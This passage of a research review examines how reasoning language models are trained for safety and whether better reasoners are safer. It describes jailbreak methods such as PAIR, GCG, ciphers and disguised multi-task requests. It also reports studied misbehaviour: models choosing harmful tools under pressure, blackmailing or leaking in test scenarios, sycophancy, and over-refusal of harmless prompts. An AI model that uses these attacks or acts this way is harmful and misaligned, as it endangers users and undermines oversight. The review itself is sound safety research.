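The choice of prompts may also have put the run without a warm-up at a disadvantage. Sun and colleagues have the warmed-up model attempt each candidate prompt several times, then favour prompts of middling difficulty, where some attempts are likely to succeed and others to fail. If they used the same selection in both runs, the prompts suited the warmed-up model better. Selection matters a great deal, since training on randomly chosen prompts never converged. Starting with easier prompts might therefore be another way to obtain early successes, without a warm-up.

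The benefit of the warm-up could be smaller for larger models. After supervised fine-tuning alone, which appears to mean after the warm-up, the share of plain StrongREJECT prompts handled safely rose from 33% to 89% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 52% to 57% for the 7-billion version, and from 77% to 77.3% for the 14-billion version. Yet all three reached at least 99% after reinforcement learning. The only comparison of training with and without a warm-up used the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where this fine-tuning had raised the score most.

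Even that jump of more than 50 points in the safety score is hard to explain, because under the paper's training settings the whole warm-up would be one tiny update. The 100 examples fit in a single batch of 128, and the model sees them only once, at a very low learning rate (the setting that controls how far each update moves the model). The settings may contain a mistake, or the fine-tuning results may come from a different run.

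### Light and heavy warm-ups

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, ask how much warm-up is best. Their method, TARS, starts from the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. DeepSeek-R1 writes four chains of thought with answers for each of 1,000 harmful prompts, and the researchers remove those with empty reasoning, which leaves about 3,600. They don't require every example to be safe, because the examples only need to show the model how to explore a request, and reinforcement learning is supposed to teach it the right verdict.

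That second stage uses 2,000 prompts with eight attempts at each. For harmful prompts, the score depends on how harmful an automatic moderation service rates the answer. For harmless ones, a separate model scores how helpful the answer is. In both cases, a response scores 0 unless it places its reasoning between the correct markers. An ordinary instruction-tuned model would presumably almost never write those markers unprompted, so it would score 0 on nearly everything. The model therefore has to learn the markers first, but this is because of the scoring rule rather than anything to do with safety.

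The TARS warm-up alone made the model refuse much less often and improved its safety only slightly. Most of the safety gain came from reinforcement learning. In *STAIR*, by contrast, the warm-up alone made the model much more resistant to jailbreaks, so TARS is a better example of a warm-up that mainly teaches form.

Kim and colleagues compared a light warm-up, which makes three passes over the examples, with a heavy one, which makes six at a learning rate more than three times as high. The heavy warm-up produced more convincing safety reasoning before reinforcement learning, but the lightly trained models did better afterward. The researchers varied the share of harmful prompts in the reinforcement learning stage from 10% to 90% and measured both resistance to attacks and willingness to answer harmless prompts. The light warm-up gave a better trade-off between the two and a wider range of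 trade-offs to choose from.

They attribute this to a lightly trained model writing more varied responses, particularly to harmless prompts, which gives reinforcement learning more to choose between. This matches the arithmetic above, in which a model that nearly always does the same thing learns as little as one that nearly always fails. But they changed the learning rate and the number of passes together, on a single small model, so we can't tell from this result how much warm-up is too much.

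A warm-up also does not guarantee that the model will keep reasoning. In early runs, Kim and colleagues used only harmful prompts in the second stage. The reward soon levelled off near its maximum, the responses became very short, and the model began to refuse harmless requests as well. When every prompt is harmful, a model can be safe without reasoning. Asked how to make a Molotov cocktail, it can apologise, remark that cocktails are sweet, or write nothing. Mixing in harmless prompts with a separate score for helpfulness prevented the collapse. The reasoning also grew longer as the share of harmless prompts increased.

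To separate the effects of reasoning and reinforcement learning, the researchers trained two more versions. One had a second round of supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning instead of reinforcement learning, with eight examples per prompt to match the eight attempts used in reinforcement learning. The other went through reinforcement learning, but its training examples and outputs contained only answers, with no reasoning. Averaged over four kinds of attack, reinforcement learning without reasoning gave a better trade-off than supervised fine-tuning with reasoning. TARS, which uses both reasoning and reinforcement learning, did better than either version.

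Which of the two partial versions is safer depends on the attack. The version without reasoning was safer against PAIR, while the version that imitates reasoning was safer against GCG, an attack that uses access to the network's internals to find a string of characters that makes the model comply. Kim and colleagues noticed that GCG sometimes makes a reasoning model write the harmful answer where its reasoning should be, then a safe answer after the marker that closes the reasoning. A model that writes only one response cannot follow a harmful answer with a safe one. But when a response contains the closing marker, they grade only the text after it, so harmful text in the reasoning does not count. Some of the apparent protection against GCG may come from this scoring.

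With 1.5 billion parameters, TARS also balanced safety and over-refusal better than the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It did slightly better than an 8-billion-parameter Llama with representation rerouting once Kim and colleagues had retrained that Llama without XSTest in its data.

They also add a result to the disagreement over what reasoning training changes inside the network. In their plots of the network's activity before the model writes anything, TARS separates GCG attacks from harmless prompts more widely than the same training without reasoning does. This agrees with Wang and colleagues and not with Mou and colleagues. But the plots are two-dimensional projections, which can distort distances.

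The main limitation for premise 2 is that every version, including the one without reasoning, first had a round of supervised fine-tuning. The experiments therefore help show how to run a warm-up, but they don't test whether safety training can work without one.

### Reinforcement learning without example reasoning

Zhang and colleagues, the AlphaAlign group, did leave it out. For a version called AlphaAlign-Zero, they took the pre-trained model Qwen2.5-3B and went directly to reinforcement learning. The model saw no example of safety reasoning and no example of a good answer. The reward was:

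- for a harmful prompt, a × format + b × refusal
- for a harmless prompt, a × format − b × refusal

Here "format" is 1 if the response contains a marked reasoning section followed by a marked answer, and "refusal" is 1 if the answer contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Each is 0 otherwise. The weights a and b are fixed in advance. Only the layout of the reasoning counts, so the model could write anything in that section. Unlike in TARS, the two terms are added, so a model can earn credit for a correct refusal before it has learned the format.

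Zhang and colleagues' charts, which don't give exact figures, show that AlphaAlign-Zero was safer than Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which Alibaba made from the same pre-trained model using a far more elaborate procedure. AlphaAlign-Zero began to recognise harmful requests early in training, and its over-refusal rate kept falling. In one example, a PAIR attack hid a request for a virus that kills plants or animals inside a story about a dying world. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct complied, while AlphaAlign-Zero wrote that the idea was dangerous and unethical, and refused.

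The full AlphaAlign method starts from instruction-tuned models and adds a reward for helpful answers to harmless prompts. The next table compares it on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning on plain refusals and supervised fine-tuning on written safety reasoning, called SCoT. WildGuardTest is a ready-made set of jailbreaks. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answers.

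| Training | WildGuardTest attacks that succeed | PAIR | GCG | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond instruction tuning | 31.6% | 67.7% | 49.0% | 88.9% |
| Imitating refusals | 18.5% | 11.5% | 5.8% | 86.5% |
| Imitating safety reasoning | 9.4% | 8.6% | 9.6% | 74.9% |
| AlphaAlign | 6.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% | 91.3% |

AlphaAlign needed fewer than 200 training steps. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was again the safest or tied for safest on nearly every attack, though the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 96.3% to 93.1%. Zhang and colleagues evaluated the models every ten steps and kept the best version, which may make the results look slightly better than they should. Even so, safety training worked on ordinary instruction-tuned models with no warm-up. Premise 2 is therefore wrong if it means that a separate fine-tuning stage has to come first, at least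 for models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

The effect on general reasoning ability was uneven. GSM8K accuracy rose by 4.4 points for the smaller Qwen model and 2.9 for the larger one, but fell by 8.3 points to 70.7% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. All three figures come from the full method, so they can't be used to judge AlphaAlign-Zero. A warm-up might have prevented the loss in Llama, which would be a benefit that safety scores don't measure, but nobody tested this.

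A defender of the warm-up can argue that AlphaAlign provides the same structure through its prompt template and format reward. The template surrounds every training prompt and includes instructions to evaluate the question's safety first, put the reasoning and the answer in separate marked sections, and decline with a particular sentence if the question is unsafe. The format reward reinforces this layout. Zhang and colleagues say that reasoning this way makes correct responses more likely at the start and early training more efficient, which is also the purpose of a warm-up.

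The answer is fair, but it also means that a paragraph of instructions can replace thousands of examples. *STAIR* and Mou et al. found that such prompts did little for safety on their own and sometimes made models easier to jailbreak. For reinforcement learning, though, a prompt only has to produce some good attempts for the training to reinforce.

Pre-training may supply the rest. Web documents contain worked solutions, ethical arguments and now many conversations with chatbots. AlphaAlign counts stock phrases such as "As an AI" and "As a language model" as refusals, and Zhang and colleagues collected these phrases from the models' initial outputs. If the pre-trained Qwen model was among those models, its pre-training data already contained a good number of refusals. AlphaAlign-Zero has no warm-up, but it still starts with what the model learned in pre-training.

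When Sun and colleagues applied AlphaAlign to distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, the models' answers became safer but their reasoning became less safe. On a benchmark that grades both, the 14-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers rose from 85% to 97%, while its score for safe reasoning fell from 38% to 15%. The 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning score fell from 25% to 13%. Some caution is warranted because a competitor ran this test, on reasoning models that Zhang and colleagues had not used. Still, the result is what one would expect from a reward that ignores the reasoning.

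A warm-up doesn't seem to fix unsound safety reasoning. TARS includes one, but in the same tests its reasoning scored only 43% on the larger model and 29% on the smaller, a few points above the untrained versions. *SAVeR²* reached 76% and 78%. When Sun and colleagues removed the part of their reward that requires a safety assessment in the reasoning, the combined score for reasoning and answers on that benchmark fell from 78 to 52. A developer who wants sound safety reasoning as well as safe answers probably has to reward that reasoning, with or without a warm-up.

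### Knowledge that a model has but does not use

The case against a warm-up depends on the model already being able to recognize what is harmful. Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;*, tested this on two reasoning models with 8 billion parameters. They showed each model the prompts that had drawn harmful answers from it, together with its own chain of thought, and asked it to judge whether it had considered safety properly. In AdvBench, a set of 520 openly harmful instructions, 35% of the prompts had drawn harmful answers from the distilled DeepSeek model. On review, the model identified the risk in 82% of those cases, but in only 45% of the cases from WildJailbreak, where the harm is disguised.

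The other model, Qwen3-8B, scores even higher, with 100% on XSTest's unsafe prompts, but that score is based on one prompt, because only 0.5% of the 200 prompts had initially succeeded against it. Its 60% on AdvBench is based on ten prompts.

The review also gives the model a strong hint by asking directly about safety. All of the prompts were harmful, so a model that flagged every prompt as unsafe would have scored 100%. The test supports the idea that the model has latent safety knowledge about openly harmful requests. But disguised requests are the main reason to teach safety reasoning, and the model missed more than half of those even with the hint.

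Miao and colleagues conclude that the model needs a point at which to apply its safety knowledge. Their method, Safe Trigger, trains the model to add a marked safety analysis between its chain of thought and its answer whenever a request looks risky. WildJailbreak's success rate against Qwen3-8B fell from 42.8% to 23.2% after supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimisation. Refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 3.2% to 4.8% after fine-tuning, then fell to 2% after preference optimisation.

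However, the first stage of Safe Trigger is a substantial warm-up, with 30,000 examples, 300 times as many as in *SAVeR²*. It teaches the model to write a marked section of analysis, which the preference optimisation stage relies on. In that stage, Miao and colleagues sample four responses to each prompt, keep the prompts for which the scores differ enough, and prefer safe responses that contain the marked analysis. Because the researchers invented the marked section, a model that had never seen it would not produce it, and there would be no such response to prefer. A template like AlphaAlign's might introduce the section without the 30,000 examples.

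### The same dispute in mathematics

Developers of mathematical reasoning models faced this choice earlier. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained R1-Zero from a pre-trained model by reinforcement learning alone, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, a 2025 survey of the company's methods, describes a reward much like AlphaAlign-Zero's, with one part for a correct answer and another for placing the reasoning between markers. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) explains that the developers also used a system prompt to set the format. During training, the model's accuracy improved, its responses grew longer, and it began to reconsider its earlier steps with phrases like "wait".

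But the reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. For the next model, R1, the developers first fine-tuned on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, which they call cold-start data (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), they did this both for readability and because they observed better performance than R1-Zero's. So in mathematics the warm-up was helpful but not necessary. It is difficult to tell how much it helped by comparing the finished models, because R1 also went through a later round of fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples and a second stage of reinforcement learning.

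Readable reasoning might matter more for safety than for mathematics. Anyone can check the answer to an equation without following the working, but a person reviewing a refusal, or a surprising decision to comply, will want to know how the model reached it. If a warm-up makes the reasoning more readable, that would be a reason to include it even if it didn't affect safety scores.

Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, offer a way to reconcile the results. They find that how much a model gains from reinforcement learning depends heavily on four habits that it may or may not show at the start:

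- verification, or checking its own results
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, or dividing a problem into smaller ones
- backward chaining, or reasoning from the desired result to what it requires

A small amount of fine-tuning on these habits led to significant gains even in models that initially lacked them. Because the researchers added the habits themselves, this is better evidence that the habits caused the gains than a comparison between models that already differed. A warm-up is therefore redundant if pre-training has already instilled the right habits, but it can make a great difference if not. This makes AlphaAlign-Zero's success with one pre-trained Qwen model weak evidence about other model families.

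We don't yet know which habits matter for safety, and Gandhi and colleagues expect the useful ones to vary with the task. Backtracking looks valuable, since a model that has begun to compile the neighbour's timetable needs to be able to stop. Backward chaining also looks valuable, if the model reasons back from the finished timetable to who would want it. Subgoal setting could do harm, because it divides the job into small steps that each look innocent. An informative experiment would start with two copies of a pre-trained model that rarely shows these habits and teach them to one copy using only harmless puzzles. Researchers would then train both copies with AlphaAlign's template and reward, and compare how safe they end up as well as how quickly their rewards rise.

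## Whether better general reasoners are safer

Premise 3 is that a model that checks its work in mathematics will also check its work when it responds to a harmful request. Researchers have tested this by comparing finished models of different ability, or by varying whether and how long a single model reasons.

### What a correlation across models can show

Comparisons of finished models usually report a rank correlation, which is +1 if two tests put the models in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation between reasoning and safety can be positive across developers even when each developer's better reasoners are less safe. Suppose one developer's three large models score 70, 75 and 80 on a reasoning test and refuse 92%, 91% and 90% of harmful requests. Another developer's three small models score 40, 45 and 50 and refuse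 62%, 61% and 60%. Within each developer's models, the better reasoner is slightly less safe, but the correlation across all six is +0.54 because the first developer makes better reasoners and also does more safety training.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of this kind with 26 chat models. The title is their word for presenting general capability gains as safety progress. They combined results from 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, including GSM8K, into one capability score, using the weighted sum that varied most across the models. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then correlated it with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher is safer.

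| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives conversational answers that people prefer | +0.79 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Does not fall back on stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids unethical play in text adventure games | −0.50 |
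| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the answer the user wants | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so ETHICS resembles another capability test. More capable models were also more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS measures moral knowledge, whereas the last two benchmarks in the table measure how a model tends to behave. This is close to the difference between latent safety knowledge and the disposition to act on it. They also warn against trusting such distinctions without measuring them. On MACHIAVELLI, scores barely differed between models, so the negative correlation reflects small differences.

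These figures can't separate reasoning ability from model size, because training compute also correlated with ETHICS scores (+0.82). The models also date from before developers trained models to write long chains of thought.

It is also unclear which benchmark should be used to measure safety. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the *Safetywashing* data to compare several safety benchmarks whose scores do not simply track capability. Three jailbreak benchmarks ranked the models similarly, but many other pairs of benchmarks barely correlated. A model's rank on sycophancy may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it resists jailbreaks.

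Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *Safety, or Just Capability?* They are a different group from the one that wrote *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*. They measured general ability with MMLU, a broad exam, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both depend heavily on knowledge, so they are imperfect measures of reasoning. They tested resistance to jailbreaks by putting 50 forbidden prompts into three published jailbreak templates. They also placed each model in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information, and counted how often it avoided doing so.

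| Correlation of general ability with | First 21 models | Enlarged set of 40 or 41 | Average within one developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 | +0.34 | +0.26 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 | −0.16 | −0.14 |

The last column is the most useful for premise 3 because it compares models from the same company. Both averages are small, with opposite signs, and they come from only six developers, some of whose models are similar in ability. After adjusting for general ability, Wang and colleagues estimated that the developer accounted for roughly 57% of the remaining variation in jailbreak resistance and 34% of that in blackmail and leaking. They don't claim this is causal, but it fits the obvious explanation that companies train their models for safety differently.

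The study also shows that correlations based on only a few models can easily mislead. Across the first seven models, two safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of the random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

As with ETHICS, models with more general ability were better at recognising danger. In R-Judge, a model reads the record of what an AI agent did and labels it safe or unsafe. Accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of +0.71 with MMLU scores. Acting safely is harder to score. AgentHarm gives models harmful tasks that take several steps, and Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 models on it despite being one of the weakest. But AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, so Llama-3.1-8B may have scored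 well partly because it failed at the tasks. It also judged nearly every harmless record in R-Judge to be unsafe.

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model's competence from affecting the measurement. They gave each model a task and two tools that could each complete it, one safe and one harmful, then told it that both achieved the same result and warned it about the harmful tool's consequences. The safe tool then kept returning errors, while messages put the model under pressure, for example by shortening a deadline. Choosing the harmful tool takes no special skill, so the choice reflects what the model is inclined to do.

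They found that this inclination was largely unrelated to general capability. Of the models they profile in detail, OpenAI's o3 chose the harmful tool least often and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it most often, 79% of the time under pressure, although both are strong reasoning models. OpenAI's o4-mini chose it 15.8% of the time when the tool's name sounded dangerous and 59.3% when the name was innocuous. The tool's description and warnings were the same, so a model that reasoned from the consequences would have had no reason to change its choice.

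The *RAPO* experiments give some support for premise 3 within a single model family. They include untrained versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, which scored 42% and 63% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Plain harmful requests from JailbreakBench succeeded 17% of the time against the smaller model and 5% against the larger one. On WildJailbreak the rates were proportionally much closer, at 71% and 62%. So the better reasoner was safer here, mainly when the harm was obvious, but it was also nearly five times the size.

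### Reasoning models with a Llama base

In *STAIR*, Zhang and colleagues compared five reasoning models. Four derive from an 8-billion-parameter Llama, which removes most of the variation in size, and the fifth is the larger QwQ-32B-Preview. The table adds the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama from their main experiments. The last column averages the StrongREJECT "goodness" scores under PAIR and the persuasive rewrite, so higher is safer.

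| Model | GSM8K | Unsafe XSTest prompts refused | StrongREJECT under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 86% | 88% | 0.41 |
| LLaMA-o1 | 79% | 27% | 0.49 |
| Skywork-o1 | 91% | 27.5% | 0.42 |
| OpenO1 | 87% | 34% | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Llama-8B | 91% | 26% | 0.33 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 95% | 88.5% | 0.46 |

The distilled DeepSeek model is better at mathematics than the ordinary Llama, yet it refuses 26% of openly unsafe prompts where the ordinary one refuses 88%. This rules out the simplest version of premise 3, on which skill at mathematics brings safety with it. It doesn't show that reasoning made the model unsafe. DeepSeek started from Meta's pre-trained Llama, not the instruction-tuned one, so the distilled model never had Meta's safety training. (Training for reasoning can also weaken safety that a model already has.)

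The gap nearly disappears under jailbreaks, where the ordinary Llama also does badly. LLaMA-o1, the weakest of the six at mathematics, resists jailbreaks best. QwQ is the strongest at mathematics and refuses the most unsafe prompts, as premise 3 predicts. But it also has four times as many parameters and a different developer.

Zhang and colleagues also tested commercial models. Averaged over the same two jailbreaks, Claude 3.5 scored 0.94, Gemini 1.5 scored 0.66 and GPT-4o scored 0.38. The full DeepSeek-R1, which had by far the most training in long reasoning of the models tested, scored lowest at 0.31, though it scored 0.96 on forbidden prompts without a jailbreak. These models are now old, but the ordering is still informative because R1's weakness can't be explained by the poor reasoning of a small model.

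### Deliberative alignment on strong and weak reasoners

A weaker version of premise 3 is that general reasoning makes safety training work better, even though it does not make a model safe by itself. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues described in December 2024, relies on this idea. Developers put a safety policy in the prompts of a model that already reasons well, and the model writes chains of thought that apply the policy to each request. They then remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on those chains, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules. Reinforcement learning follows.

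When asked for the neighbour's timetable, such a model should recall a rule about tracking private individuals and work out whether it covers a list of her movements. General reasoning ability could help with the second step, since no rule will mention gym classes and school runs.

OpenAI tested the method on its own models. Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce it on two weaker models, OpenO1 and the distilled DeepSeek model. They took 25,000 safety-related prompts, had OpenAI's o1-preview draft safety policies, and organised the policies by hand. They asked each model to reason from the policies and decide whether to refuse, kept the responses in which it refused successfully, and fine-tuned the model on them.

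| | OpenO1, before and after | Distilled DeepSeek, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, no jailbreak | 0.68 → 0.90 | 0.56 → 0.98 |
| StrongREJECT, PAIR | 0.34 → 0.38 | 0.30 → 0.58 |
| StrongREJECT, persuasive rewrite | 0.35 → 0.44 | 0.36 → 0.59 |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts refused | 34% → 79% | 26% → 78% |
| GSM8K | 87.4% → 86.6% | 91.3% → 91.1% |

Both models became much better at refusing plain harmful requests, with almost no loss in mathematics, but they remained easy to jailbreak. Zhang and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the models' limited reasoning ability, too few complex training examples, and the lack of reinforcement learning. Only the first would support premise 3. The model that was better at mathematics improved more at resisting jailbreaks, as we would expect if the premise were true, but two models are far too few to establish a pattern.

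The finished *STAIR* model's results make limited reasoning ability a less convincing explanation. The model scores 87.6% on GSM8K, about the same as OpenO1, yet it reaches 0.79 against PAIR and 0.97 against the persuasive rewrite. Different training can therefore teach a model of that size and ability to resist these attacks. A direct comparison with o1 would have been more informative, but Zhang and colleagues left it out because OpenAI's service kept warning them about jailbreak attempts.

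### Switching reasoning on and off

Some models can answer with or without a chain of thought, so comparing the two modes keeps the developer and model size the same. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) included such pairs in a test of 23 models that planned tasks for robots.

In one example, a person tells a robot to put down a knife and mentions that a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table completes the task, but the child could reach it there, so a safe plan puts it in a drawer. The scene description given to the model includes the child near the table but does not label any actions as dangerous. A program then runs the plan and checks it against danger rules hidden from the model, so the verdict does not depend on another language model.

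The benchmark measures whether a plan reaches its goal (feasibility) and whether it does so without triggering a danger (safety). The table shows how the scores changed, in percentage points, when the models reasoned first.

| Model | Feasibility | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | +47.8 | +37.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | −9.2 | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | −21.8 | −12.5 |

Safety rose where planning improved and fell where planning got worse. To find out whether the models had also become more alert to danger, Zhang, Qu and colleagues use another measure, safety intention. It is the share of plans that would avoid danger even if some of their steps were impossible to carry out. Across all 23 models, the three measures fit a simple formula closely:

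safety ≈ feasibility × safety intention

When the DeepSeek model reasoned, its feasibility rose from 51.5% to 99.3% and its safety intention from 46.4% to 56.7%. By the formula, the increase in plans that worked accounts for between two thirds and five sixths of the model's gain in safety, depending on which change one counts first.

Larger models also improved much more in feasibility than in safety intention. Among 18 open models with 3 to 671 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size was associated with 26.8 more points of feasibility but only 4.5 more points of safety intention. Llama-3.2-3B had a safety intention of 41.4%, and Llama-3.1-405B, which is more than a hundred times larger, had 52%. This weakens the case for premise 3, because seeing that a child could reach the knife is the kind of inference that better general reasoning should improve.

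However, the measure may understate the difference. The program skips any action that does not exist in the task, so a weak model that writes nonsense triggers no danger and is scored as having good intentions. Zhang, Qu and colleagues checked the measure against more than 100,000 results and found no contradictions, but a contradiction could appear only when the plan was feasible. They also inspected 50 plans by hand and agreed with every label. These checks make a large error unlikely, though the smallest models produced hardly any feasible plans to check.

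Three proprietary reasoning models did much better. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting reached a safety intention of 81.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 71.6%. Zhang, Qu and colleagues suggest that a high score may need both reasoning and proprietary training, since models with only one of these scored lower. The open reasoning models stayed below 57%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, proprietary models they class as non-reasoning, scored 50.3% and 54.5%. The companies disclose too little about their training to confirm this explanation. Gemini 3 Pro still produced a dangerous plan on more than 28% of tasks, although it failed to produce a working plan on only 0.4%.

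The instructions in these tasks are all harmless, so a robot that plans better has more chances to do the job safely. With a harmful request, reasoning can have the opposite effect. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* tests distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, with the chain of thought on and off. On WildJailbreak, the models were far safer with it off. The score counts only whether the model refuses, so more competent harmful answers can't explain the difference. But all of the prompts were harmful, so the models may have refused more requests of every kind with the chain of thought off.

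### Giving a model more time to reason

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI made a finer comparison by varying how long a model reasons. They let o1-preview and o1-mini use more computation for reasoning, without training them against the attacks. Many attacks then succeeded less often, in some cases hardly ever, although there were exceptions. OpenAI had already trained both models for safety, so the result supports the view that extra reasoning helps a model apply what it has learned, but does not show that reasoning can replace safety training.

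*STAIR* instead uses extra computation to generate several candidate responses from the finished model, or several candidates for each step. A second model, trained to score the candidates, picks the best. Searching step by step raised the average StrongREJECT score under jailbreaks from 0.88 to 0.94 and the win rate on a general helpfulness test by more than three points. This benefit also depends on earlier training, because the scoring model had been trained to rate safe reasoning higher.

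In *RAPO*, Wei and colleagues examined what the extra text contains by giving Qwen3-1.7B harmful prompts of increasing complexity and classifying each sentence of its reasoning chains as related to safety or not.

| Harmful prompts | Average tokens in the chain | Safety share when it refused | Safety share when it complied | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 371 | 55.1% | 27.2% | 9% |
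| Indirect, such as role-play | 712 | 41.9% | 18.7% | 36% |
| Complex, such as ciphers or logical traps | 1,096 | 24.8% | 6.4% | 58% |

The model's reasoning was three times as long for the most complex prompts as for explicit ones, but attacks using the most complex prompts succeeded six times as often. Longer reasoning therefore did not protect the model when most of it was about how to carry out the task. This is consistent with the OpenAI result because that result compares longer and shorter reasoning about the same attacks, while here the prompts also differ.

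Reasoning chains that ended in refusal contained a larger share of safety reasoning at every level. Wei and colleagues take this as evidence that more safety reasoning leads to refusal, but the refusal could also be settled first and increase that share. A model that will refuse has little to write about except safety, while one that will comply uses most of its chain to work on the task.

### How much safety reasoning a request needs

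Wei and colleagues argue that safety reasoning must grow with the complexity of the prompt. They represent a prompt as the average of one harmful concept, c₀, and k harmless ones that disguise it:

prompt = (c₀ + c₁ + … + cₖ) / (k + 1)

Suppose somebody asks for the neighbour's timetable as part of a request to plot a novel, test a calendar app and translate the result into French. The three other tasks make k equal to 3, and the harmful part is a quarter of the request. Each safety judgement in the model's chain of thought pushes it towards refusing. As k grows, the harmful part becomes a smaller share of the request, and Wei and colleagues prove that the number of judgements needed for a refusal must grow at least in proportion to k. The proof assumes that a model learns from its own chain of thought in a simplified way, so it illustrates the argument but doesn't establish it for real models.

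The method trains a model to begin each reasoning chain with a safety paragraph of suitable length. After a warm-up on 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts, reinforcement learning scores the paragraph and the answer separately. The paragraph scores 1 if it suits the prompt's complexity, 0 if it is too thin or too long, and −1 if it has no safety content. The answer scores 1 if it refuses a harmful prompt or helps with a harmless one, and −1 if it does not.

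On WildJailbreak, the success rate of attacks fell from 62.3% to 7.4% for Qwen3-8B, and from 68.7% to 5.6% for a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. An attack counted as successful if a classifier found harmful text in either the reasoning or the answer. General ability fell slightly, with Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro dropping from 63% to 60.3%. The share of XSTest's harmless prompts that Qwen3-8B answered fell from 99.2% to 90.4%.

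The paper's ablation only modestly supports the idea that length is what matters. For Qwen3-1.7B, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 36.1% after the warm-up. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only a suitable safety paragraph lowered it to 34.4%, rewarding only the answer lowered it to 22.3%, and rewarding both lowered it to 15.8%. Rewarding the paragraph therefore helped, but most of the improvement came from rewarding the answer.

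Two other methods suggest that much less text can be enough. SAFEPATH, published in 2025, trains a reasoning model to start its chain of thought with an eight-token reminder to think about safety, and leaves the rest untouched. Chen and colleagues' method, PreSafe, uses no written safety reasoning. They take a safe model, such as a reasoning model with its chain of thought switched off, and train a small classifier to predict which prompts it refuses. They then train the reasoning model to encode the same prediction in its internal representation of the prompt, before it writes anything. At the same time, they fine-tune it to refuse harmful requests directly and to reason as usual about harmless ones. After training, they discard the component that reads the prediction.

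Chen and colleagues tested PreSafe on six reasoning models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The share of plain StrongREJECT prompts that the models failed to refuse fell from 26–67% to 2.9–7.1%. On WildJailbreak, it fell from 51–64% to 14–25%. When they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model without the internal prediction, 53.6% of the WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded, compared with 18.8% for the full method. Training on direct refusals alone again did poorly against disguised requests, and changing the model's early representation blocked many of these attacks without any written safety reasoning.

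The drawback is some over-refusal. After training, the six models refused between 7% and 14% of 500 ordinary requests, which were not chosen to look suspicious. Two of the six refused fewer of these requests than the original model did.

The two groups' results are hard to compare because they tested different requests and graded them differently.

| | *RAPO* | PreSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | JailbreakBench, HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
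| Disguised requests | WildJailbreak, SorryBench with attacks | 250 WildJailbreak prompts |
| Other jailbreaks | PAIR and a similar attack, adapted to the model | Ready-made PAIR, GCG and handwritten prompts |
| Harmless requests | XSTest | Ordinary requests from Alpaca |
| Text that the grader reads for harm | Chain of thought and answer | Refusal or compliance |

Both methods nearly eliminate failures on plain harmful requests, at least for the Qwen3 models, so a long analysis seems unnecessary for those requests. *RAPO* has lower failure rates than PreSafe on WildJailbreak, which is consistent with its claim that complex prompts need more reasoning. The PAIR results are harder to compare because the tests differed. PAIR succeeded at most 3.7% of the time against PreSafe, but with prompts written in advance. *RAPO* was tested against an attacker that kept adjusting its prompts, and PAIR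 succeeded 17% of the time against Qwen3-1.7B, even though the attacker was only a 1.7-billion-parameter model. PAIR succeeded 14% of the time against a simpler method that has the model state the user's intent.

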